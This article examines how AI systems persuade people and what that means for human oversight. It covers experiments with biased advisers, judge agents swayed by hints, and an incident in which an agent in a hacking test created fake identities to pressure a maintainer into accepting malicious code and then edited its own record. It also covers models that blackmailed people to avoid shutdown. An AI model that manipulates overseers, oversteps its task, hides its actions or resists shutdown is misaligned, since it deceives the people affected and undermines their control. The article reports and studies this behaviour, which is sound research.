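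In the Science study, tailoring arguments to the individual barely made them more persuasive, though many people have worried about it. The AI Security Institute has found that AI models can infer hidden personal facts about people, which might help a system choose what to tell a particular overseer. The small gain from tailoring suggests that such facts may not add much, but the study mostly gave models details such as a person's age, political party and initial opinion. A persuader might find it more useful to know that an engineer is worried about tomorrow's deadline.

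Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive, raising their effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less effective, and some techniques that psychologists recommend worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with an average gain of 0.3 points.

### More claims, more mistakes

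The models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. Across the Science study, the checkers rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was instructed to rely on information and 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

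The errors don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The errors probably occur because a model that has to produce many claims quickly runs out of good ones.

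In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false (the correlation was only 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims also persuaded people about equally well. A reviewer overseeing an AI system therefore learns very little from their sense of whether it is being honest. A reviewer who looks up the claims can judge them much better, but the participants had no particular reason to do that.

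Similar problems appeared in an election study in Nature by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*. They assigned people to talk to an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. According to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This effect is much smaller than those on policy opinions, probably because most people had already made up their minds about Trump, but it is larger than political video advertisements usually achieve.

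Nature Asia (2025) points out that the AI persuaded participants in the election study even though they knew it would try to. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai were uneasy about the models' accuracy. Even models instructed to be truthful can spread more errors on one side of an argument than the other because of imbalances in what they have learned. An AI system could mislead an overseer in the same way, without being told to deceive.

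### From opinions to actions

Experiments that measure behaviour are more relevant to oversight than surveys of opinion. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

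Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and Claude raised 21.3 pence more. Claude persuaded more people to give than the canvassers did, and its donors gave more on average. The common summary that AI was three times as effective as professional fundraisers compares this extra money, not total donations. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but Claude's lead of 14.7 pence is very unlikely to be due to chance.

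*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute, describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI system talked to each participant for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as facial recognition or child poverty, without revealing this aim. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

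In the first experiment, the conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which used newer models and a partly different set of petitions, the share rose by 19.7 points, from about 21% to about 40% (Faisal, 2026, *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*). This increase is easier to interpret than a percentage-point change in opinion, because it means that about 20 of every 100 people who talked to the AI signed when they otherwise would not have.

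The second experiment compared eight ways of persuading people to act, and all of them worked. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures, adding only 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6, and letting the model combine all the techniques added 23.7. In both experiments, the conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A modest relationship between the two effects would have been hard to detect in the second experiment, which had only eight strategies that all did fairly well, but none appeared in the first either, which compared 15 conditions.

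One likely reason is that the two effects came from different people. The AI changed the opinions of people who had not supported a petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who already supported it and needed a push. Someone who reviews an AI agent's requests may be more like the second group, because most requests are reasonable and the reviewer probably starts out inclined to approve. The agent would only have to get the reviewer to act before they formed a considered objection.

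The tie in persuasiveness between slowed AI and coached debaters is also less reassuring because Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI only when measuring opinions. If information matters less for actions, limiting how much of it a system can provide may not protect people as well when the system is persuading them to act.

### How long the effects last

The effects fade considerably. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from the debater and canvasser experiments, and 2,782 people rated the same policies between five and ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. When the donors received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much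 they gave. In the Science study, slightly more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

Whether a persuasive effect fades hardly matters for a quick approval, but the effect of a single conversation may wear off before a company decides whether to release a model. The people who make that decision may consult AI systems every day, though, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

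### Why earlier studies found a tie

As recently as 2025, the evidence suggested that AI systems and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference (Hedges' *g*) was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

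The studies behind the average differed greatly. Their models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, and in seven of the 12 comparisons people read a single message instead of having a conversation. In the later Science study, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A written message also removes the AI's speed advantage, because the human author can spend hours on it.

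Format can't be the whole explanation. Five of the older comparisons involved conversations, and when Hölbling and colleagues looked at format alone, it made no significant difference. It did matter once they also accounted for the model and the subject, but they warn that 12 results are too few to support that analysis. The newer experiments also used models with more recent post-training and told them to argue with information, both of which increased persuasion in the Science study. No one has repeated an old experiment while changing one of these things at a time, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. The older average is still a poor guide to current systems, since Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025.

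### How far this applies to overseers

All these participants had agreed to take part, and most were paid about £12 an hour for their attention. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change under such "enforced exposure". Outside experiments, people can close the window, which may be one reason effects there look weak so far, but people who oversee AI systems usually can't do that.

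The low stakes in these experiments make the results harder to apply to human oversight. A participant might get some unwanted emails after signing the wrong petition, or lose a £1 bonus by giving it away. An engineer who grants an AI agent too much access may have to explain it to their manager, so they have more reason to be careful. The engineer can also check whether a cloud role allows more than a task requires, if they take the time, because that is a matter of fact. A participant asked whether Britain should adopt a policy has no answer to look up, because the question depends partly on values.

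Most importantly, no participant in these experiments had the job of refusing bad requests, a colleague to consult, or any reason to suspect that the system had a stake in the outcome. The AI systems were following researchers' instructions to persuade.

Expertise might help overseers resist persuasion, but the evidence is weak. In the experiments with debaters, the AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The difference is small, and because it concerns only the AI systems' lead over humans, it doesn't show whether the more knowledgeable participants were harder to persuade in general. People who have read more than average about a government policy are also a poor proxy for engineers reviewing software they work on every day.

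## Experiments on people who rely on a biased AI adviser

Overseers usually work with an AI system on a task they understand and sign off at the end. The Anthropic trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues is closer to this situation than the experiments on petitions and policy opinions. Fifty professional analysts each spent about an hour on a statistical analysis using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, then made a recommendation. Each analyst's agent had a hidden instruction to take a particular side on five questions along the way.

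The participants knew the methods. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, all of them worked in Python or R and had passed a test on causal inference, the part of statistics that separates what a programme caused from what would have happened without it. Nine in ten rated themselves proficient or expert. But almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less, according to the German report KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

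The analysts' client was Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and set a threshold of roughly a 3% to 4% productivity gain. It did not define productivity, so the analysts had to make four analytical decisions before they could recommend anything. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

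| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Change over time on farms that joined, against the change on farms that did not | Direct comparison of farms, with adjustments for their differences |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled in the service | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |
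| Recommendation | Extend the service | Discontinue it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in every row. A separate coin flip for each participant and row determined which one the agent argued for. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data alone, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

### How one choice can decide the answer

Each analytical choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. One such choice is how to measure productivity. Suppose the service raised harvests by 6% and operating costs by 4% (these numbers are invented). Yield per hectare would then rise by 6%, so the board should extend the service, but yield per unit of cost would rise by only about 1.9% (1.06 ÷ 1.04 − 1), so by that measure the board should drop it.

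An agent that favoured the first measure could truthfully argue that farmers can't easily get more land, so what matters is how much they grow on the land they have. One that favoured the second could argue, also truthfully, that a farmer who spends more to grow more may be no better off. A careful analyst might give the board both figures, but an analyst who hears one of these arguments while still getting to know the data may never think to calculate the other figure.

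This seems to have happened often. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one on 77% of the decisions, and that the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39%. The agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose differently. KIberblick compares the agent's role to the first person to name a number in a meeting. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in 1974 as anchoring, in which later judgments stay close to the first proposal, whoever made it.

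### What the coin flip changed

Across all four analytical decisions combined, the analysts agreed with their agents 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Herdağdelen and colleagues measure the effect as the share of people who chose an option when their agent argued for it, minus the share who chose it when their agent argued for the alternative. If 86% follow the agent whichever option it argues for, the two shares are 86% and 14%, and the difference is 72 points, which is what the trial found. An effect that large is very unlikely to be chance, even with 50 people.

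Many of these analysts probably had no opinion to change, so the results for those who had already stated a view are more informative. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched sides. Some would have changed their minds anyway, but the rate was 53 percentage points higher than when the agent agreed. The agent usually spoke first, so this estimate probably rests on a few dozen decisions, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

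The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend extending the service if their agent favoured it (*p* = 0.069). A gap at least that large would turn up about 7% of the time even if the agent's view made no difference, so the result misses the usual 5% standard. The agent's lean also appeared to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but that result is even less certain (*p* = 0.110). A trial this small could easily miss a moderate effect, so these results are poor evidence that the analysts kept control of the recommendation.

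There is also some evidence that they lost control of it earlier. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue just from which way the agent had leaned on the four analytical decisions, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating, but the mechanism is easy to follow. An analyst who adopts yield per hectare in the invented example arrives at a 6% gain, and the recommendation follows without further argument from the agent.

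This matters for decisions made higher up in an organisation. A manager deciding whether to release a model reads a report after somebody has chosen which failures to count and what to compare them with. The manager might resist an AI system that openly argued for release, but still accept a report in which the system had influenced those choices.

### What the analysts said afterwards

When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices after the task, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants still recalled most of their decisions accurately. None suspected that somebody had assigned the agent its views. Those who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident as the rest.

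The 15% figure is weaker evidence of unawareness than it appears, because people who justify a statistical method normally give reasons for the method, and few would say where they first heard them. Some of the analysts may have known where their arguments came from. Either way, someone auditing their work would find no trace of the agent in the written justification. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't fully measure its influence.

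Alex Imas of Google DeepMind described the result as classic subliminal manipulation, according to 新智元, but it is a borderline case under Google DeepMind's definitions. The agent gave honest reasons but hid that a coin flip had determined its position, so its conduct meets the 2024 definition of rational persuasion but not the 2026 one. The analysts also might not feel "played" if they found out, since they could still defend every choice they had made.

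In *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, Wright (2026) connects the trial to automation bias, but more careful checking would not have helped. KIberblick notes that a review looking only for errors can't find this kind of influence.

### Whether expertise protects people

Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the AI agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). A sample of fifty people is too small to rule out a modest benefit from any of these, but older research that didn't involve language models points the same way. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave property listings with altered prices to undergraduates and to estate agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience. The altered prices swayed both groups' judgments equally. The students admitted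 that the listed price had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

In another of its examples, where the task had right answers, fifty professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the aid. Six is a very small sample, but these were the readers a hospital would most want to rely on.

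*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports more encouraging evidence from 20 professionals who took a data-science hiring test with the same AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more got through more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts completed less of the test, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. Expertise may therefore help people find errors but offer little protection when the agent recommends one of two sound options. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on 20 people taking one test and 50 taking another.

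### How far the trial's result extends

The trial used one task with synthetic data, and its participants knew the statistics but were new to agriculture. An engineer with five years of experience on the same software would presumably have more opinions of their own. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun, so early results could have influenced the plan, though hardly enough to produce a gap of 72 points. The trial also had no group that worked with a human colleague who argued for one side, so it can't show that people defer to AI more than they would to a confident person.

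Although the agent's views in this experiment were assigned, models also have views of their own. With no assigned side, the agent made the same five choices in 91% of runs, out of 32 possible combinations. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found consistent preferences in all five of the leading models tested. The models' advice to simulated users about donations reflected those preferences, although nobody had told the models to act on them. The study found no sign that preferences affected the models' performance on complex agentic tasks. A model's preferences may therefore influence its advice without affecting its other work, and a company that tested only the quality of that work would miss them. None of this shows that the preferences serve an aim such as escaping control.

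A model's natural lean is in one way worse than random choice, because it pushes everyone who uses the model in the same direction. If analysts follow the model's usual choices as readily as they followed the assigned ones, and their four decisions are independent, about 55% (0.86⁴) would make all four choices as the model would, compared with 6% (1 in 16) if they chose at random. Ten teams that used the same model might largely agree, and their client might mistake this for ten independent confirmations. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety. This would be a common-cause failure of the human reviewers, because the shared model could lead them to the same choices even if they never spoke to one another.

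### Advisers with a hidden aim

Neither option in the farm analysis was wrong, so the trial can't show whether people would follow an AI adviser into a bad decision. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 participants and GPT-4o. PNAS published the final version on 14 September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) gives its main figures.

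Each participant worked through three everyday scenarios. Some participants made purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others dealt with emotional problems, such as a fight with a close friend or criticism at work. Each scenario had four options, one of which suited the described person best. In the shopping scenarios, the three bad options were a product that did not exist, one with too many features at too high a price, and one that was cheap at first but required a subscription. Participants rated all four options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

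The neutral adviser had instructions to help the participant. A second adviser had the hidden aim of earning points. It got 100 if the participant ended up preferring one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the best option. A third had the same aim and a list of influence tactics from the psychological literature, including charm, guilt and false urgency. All three could see the participant's personality profile.

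The biased advisers raised people's odds of preferring the inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Most people still thought well of the adviser that had misled them.

| Adviser | Called it helpful: financial | Called it helpful: emotional | Noticed signs of a motive: financial | Noticed signs of a motive: emotional |
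|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.5% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

Giving the biased adviser the list of tactics did not reliably increase its effect. In the 2025 preprint, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of financial decisions and 42% of emotional ones, whether or not the adviser had the list. When measured by people's ratings, the tactics seemed to increase the adviser's influence somewhat in financial decisions and reduce it in emotional ones. The tactics may also have made the bias easier to notice, since about twice as many people in the financial scenarios mentioned a possible motive when the adviser had the list.

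Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people, but their experiment didn't test a hidden objective alone. Even the adviser without the textbook list of tactics was instructed to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and personality-related vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, so it may have arrived at many of the same tactics without the list. The comparison therefore shows that the list adds little to what GPT-4o could already do with such instructions. It doesn't show that an adviser with a hidden aim but no instructions to exploit anyone would do as much damage.

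The stakes were also imaginary. Participants spent no money, and each chose on behalf of a person described in a few lines, whose needs they may not have cared about much. Even after talking to the neutral adviser, people moved to a harmful option in more than a quarter of the financial decisions.

An adviser's popularity is generally a poor guide to its influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice*, Cheung (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided how much to donate after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ across the three groups. Claude did raise donations in the charity experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, but it had been instructed to seek them. An adviser without such instructions may persuade some people to give more and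 others to give less, leaving the average unchanged. The studies are compatible if the effect depends mostly on whether the advice consistently pushes one way.

### What happens when people push back

The participants in these experiments mostly accepted what the AI told them. A sceptical overseer would question it, and a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) examined how GPT-4 responded to such questioning. As Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The researchers, who included Kate Kellogg of MIT, logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive techniques in GPT-4's replies.

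When a consultant questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 typically added statistics and other supporting information. If the consultant persisted, the model apologised, flattered them and assured them that it was making an effort, but did not change its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider range of appeals, making claims about its credibility, restating its logic and trying to build rapport. In one reply it blamed the user, apologising for the confusion and then saying that they had not supplied any financial data.

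A good adviser defends a recommendation that is right, but the model defended wrong ones too, so a consultant would learn very little by judging an answer on how well the model defended it. Each further question also gave the model another chance to persuade. Steven Randazzo, a coauthor of the study, suggests that some people may end up "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. These people would not have changed their minds, but an approval record would look the same as if they had.

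OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by late 2026 it was several generations behind. Its replies may have depended on habits from training that later models lack or have replaced with others, such as giving in too quickly. A catalogue of the model's replies also can't show how many consultants it persuaded, or how many would have accepted the same recommendation without asking anything. Another coauthor, Hila Lifshitz, calls the entire arrangement of keeping a human in the loop "compromised", a claim far broader than 72 people and one model from 2023 can support. The study still offers a narrower, useful lesson that asking an AI system to justify itself is a weak test of whether it is right, and that overseers need some evidence from another source.

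### Whether deference is a failure when the adviser is usually right

Eleven other analysts chose to do the farm task without AI. According to IT之家, 55% of their analyses (six of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% (three of 50) of those done with the agent, and they took a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. Because the researchers did not assign analysts to this group at random, its members may have differed from the others in skill or habits. Still, the gap is too wide to dismiss, and an organisation that took the agent away to preserve its analysts' independence might end up with much worse analyses.

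Deference can also make people's judgments less one-sided. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The AI adviser was measurably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and mostly gave reasons for the option they already favoured. On average, its advice weakened people's leanings, apparently because the information in it outweighed the flattery. Making the adviser more sycophantic reduced this effect. Most experts surveyed beforehand had expected the advice to reinforce people's leanings.

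When the analysts switched sides, they showed a willingness to reconsider, which is a good quality in an overseer. But a coin flip had determined which side they were persuaded to take, and none of them suspected it.

People who only want to be right as often as possible should defer to any adviser that is right more often than they are, unless they can tell which of its answers are wrong. But the purpose of oversight is to catch the rare bad recommendation. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 990 are good and ten would give it more access than it should have. An overseer who approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches none of the ten. A more sceptical overseer who catches five of them but wrongly refuses 5% of the good recommendations is right less than 95% of the time.

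The sceptic accepts about 50 wrong refusals to stop five bad approvals, which is worthwhile if a bad approval does more than about ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal. It probably doesn't for a formatting change in a document, but it certainly does if the agent could copy out a model's weights. The calculation leaves out the time the sceptic spends checking, which would raise this threshold, and assumes that the overseer can tell good recommendations from bad ones better than chance. People who have stopped forming their own views may lose that ability.

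An adviser's good record also counts for less if its mistakes are not random, as with the assistant that Barnes imagined. An agent might answer hundreds of coding questions correctly and give slanted advice only about its own permissions, where its aim differs from the user's. Its correct answers about code would then be almost no evidence that its advice about permissions is sound.

The research above doesn't quite cover the farm analysis, where both options were defensible. Herdağdelen and colleagues observe that research on overreliance normally assumes a right answer, so that accepting a wrong recommendation is overreliance and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Neither term fits an analyst who lets the agent choose between two sound methods. The analyst may simply have saved time, but people who rely on the analyst's signature can be misled. A board that asks for an expert's opinion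 on an AI-assisted analysis believes it is getting a second judgment, when the expert may only be repeating the agent's. Organisations could reserve time for decisions that need independent thought, and experts could record their own view before they hear the agent's.

### Using AI to check AI

The BCG researchers recommend "judge agents", AI systems that criticise the output of other AI systems. A judge doesn't get tired and can read every log, but it can also be swayed. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested four AI judges on whether an agent had completed its task, first without a hint and then with one that contradicted their verdict. In one deliberately weak version of the hint, someone admitted to having only skimmed the record and thought the agent might not have finished. Depending on the judge, that remark turned 7% to 14% of correct verdicts into wrong ones.

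In practice, judges are likely to see stronger hints than this. The record they read may include the agent's own assessment of its work, or a note from a person who has already approved it. If the agent's assessment swayed the person, and the person's approval then sways an AI judge, the judge's check adds little to the person's.

People can also unintentionally bias the AI systems they consult. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes an experiment in which three commercial research agents searched the same financial data for a signal that could help time investments. The experiment varied one sentence in the agents' instructions. When told that timing was very unlikely to work, the agent running Claude Opus reached a positive conclusion 32% of the time, compared with 46% when the sentence was left out and 61% when told that earlier research had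 found a genuine signal. The other two agents' results varied even more.

Some of that change is reasonable, because good researchers take earlier findings into account. But the agents relied on a single sentence that gave no evidence, and the optimistic version also led them to draw more positive conclusions from data that contained no signal. If an overseer suspects that a system is safe and says so when asking an AI model to analyse the test results, the model may report that the system is safe even when the results don't show it.

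Safety testing involves many choices like those in the farm analysis, such as which failures to count, which earlier model to compare with, and how to weigh a rare serious failure against many trivial ones. Herdağdelen and colleagues worry that the views built into AI systems will determine how such choices are made in the research meant to keep AI safe. If a company uses a model to help evaluate its successor, the two may share preferences as well as training data. Staff could confirm that every calculation was correct and still have let the model's preferences determine what counted as safe.

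## Tests and incidents in which AI systems tried to influence people

The AI systems that beat the debaters and steered the analysts were told to take a side. A system's propensity to influence people is its tendency to try without such instructions. Judging it requires knowing who chose the aim and who chose persuasion as the means. An agent given a task might choose persuasion on its own because somebody stands in the way. A system that talked an engineer out of shutting it down, when nobody had asked it to stay running, would have chosen both the aim and the means.

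### Persuading on request

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a study from FAR.AI, tested how willing models are to persuade when asked. It covered 600 topics, from whether cake is better than pie to whether the user should kidnap people for ransom. A second AI model played the user, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Because no real person was the target, the study could include topics that would be unethical to test on people. The method doesn't measure whether the attempts would work.

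Every model tried to persuade on harmless topics, and many also tried on harmful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining ISIS. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried in around 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused 10% to 40% of the plainly harmful requests, but almost none after the researchers trained it further on harmful examples. After they reported their findings to Google, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme views. All these models were out of date by late 2026, but the results still show that a developer, or anyone who can retrain a model, can quickly make it more or less willing to argue for harmful views.

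One of the study's six categories covers attempts to get around controls, for example by arguing "You should grant me root access to the system". A model that will argue for this on request has weak safeguards against misuse. But the person who typed the request chose the aim and the means, so the model's compliance is poor evidence that it would make such an attempt unprompted. Training a model to refuse requests may not help much against unprompted attempts, because nobody would have asked for them.

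### The July 2026 incident

The best evidence that an AI system will choose persuasion on its own comes from a hacking test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

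In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge indirectly by getting malicious code into a public open-source project. Maintainers of such projects review outside contributions before accepting them. The agent researched this project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages to other real people, some with harmful content and some meant to trick them.

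The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious examined it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, through "human vigilance" rather than a technical barrier. AISI's staff noticed the problem only because their general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. They shut everything down within about an hour, three days after the behaviour had begun.

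The maintainer could approve or refuse something Mythos 5 needed, as an overseer could, but was not its overseer. The invented supporters combined deception with social pressure, and editing the record was also deception. Nobody had told the agent to influence anyone. It used manipulation as a means to the aim AISI had given it, and AISI describes this as a by-product of pursuing the task.

The test was unusually permissive. AISI had allowed internet access, so the agents did not break out of anything, and it had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. Its instructions didn't forbid the agents to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because the agent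 behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed.

These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use. They matter less to whether the model would behave this way at all, because a filter blocks an action without removing the tendency behind it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. The nine runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so the figure is hard to treat as a rate even within this test. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

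### Replaying the incident

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the incident would reflect a misunderstanding more than a willingness to deceive people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the episode offline, with another AI system simulating the outside world's responses.

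An agent on a long task regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. At each stage they let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

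After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and fall outside the task. Yet with all 16 clarifications in place, it continued in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25. Other models had a similar gap between answers and actions, though for some the gap almost disappeared when they were asked whether the maintainer was real instead of whether anyone would be harmed. An evaluator who only asked a model for its view of such an attack could therefore judge the model far too favourably.

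Mythos 5's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often bad. It pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. It cited dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial world, although the year was 2026. It also argued that responsible designers would never send it after a stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. That argument assumes that the designers had sent it after the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

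They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let a model finish its task, but they could not confirm the cause because they lacked the necessary details of Anthropic's training. The errors were one-sided, and less capable Anthropic models made fewer of them, which supports this explanation.

An agent's bad reasoning can mislead its overseers even if nothing in the system is directed at misleading them. A supervisor who relied on the agent's summary would have read about personas in an exercise and seen nothing wrong. In a separate incident at Anthropic, an automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 either, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

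### Other models, other scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting after several failed attempts. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
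| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These are rates of attempted attack, and only some attempts included pressure on a human reviewer. For instance, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but tried to influence a reviewer in only 6%. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that holds back mainly for practical reasons might attempt an attack where the obstacles are smaller.

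Before release, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 roughly comparable in its alignment tests, which gave little warning of the gap between them. About three-quarters of Opus 4.8's runs ended early because it reasoned at such length, so its 8% may be too low, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

Mythos 5 was working on the task AISI had set, but in a series of experiments from 2025, models acted on something closer to an aim of their own. Researchers had models act as agents inside fictional companies, where a model could learn that someone planned to shut it down and that this person had something to hide. Models from several developers resorted to blackmail, although nobody had asked them to prevent the shutdown. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), notes that in other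 scenarios from the series, models engaged in corporate espionage and even took actions that would have killed someone.

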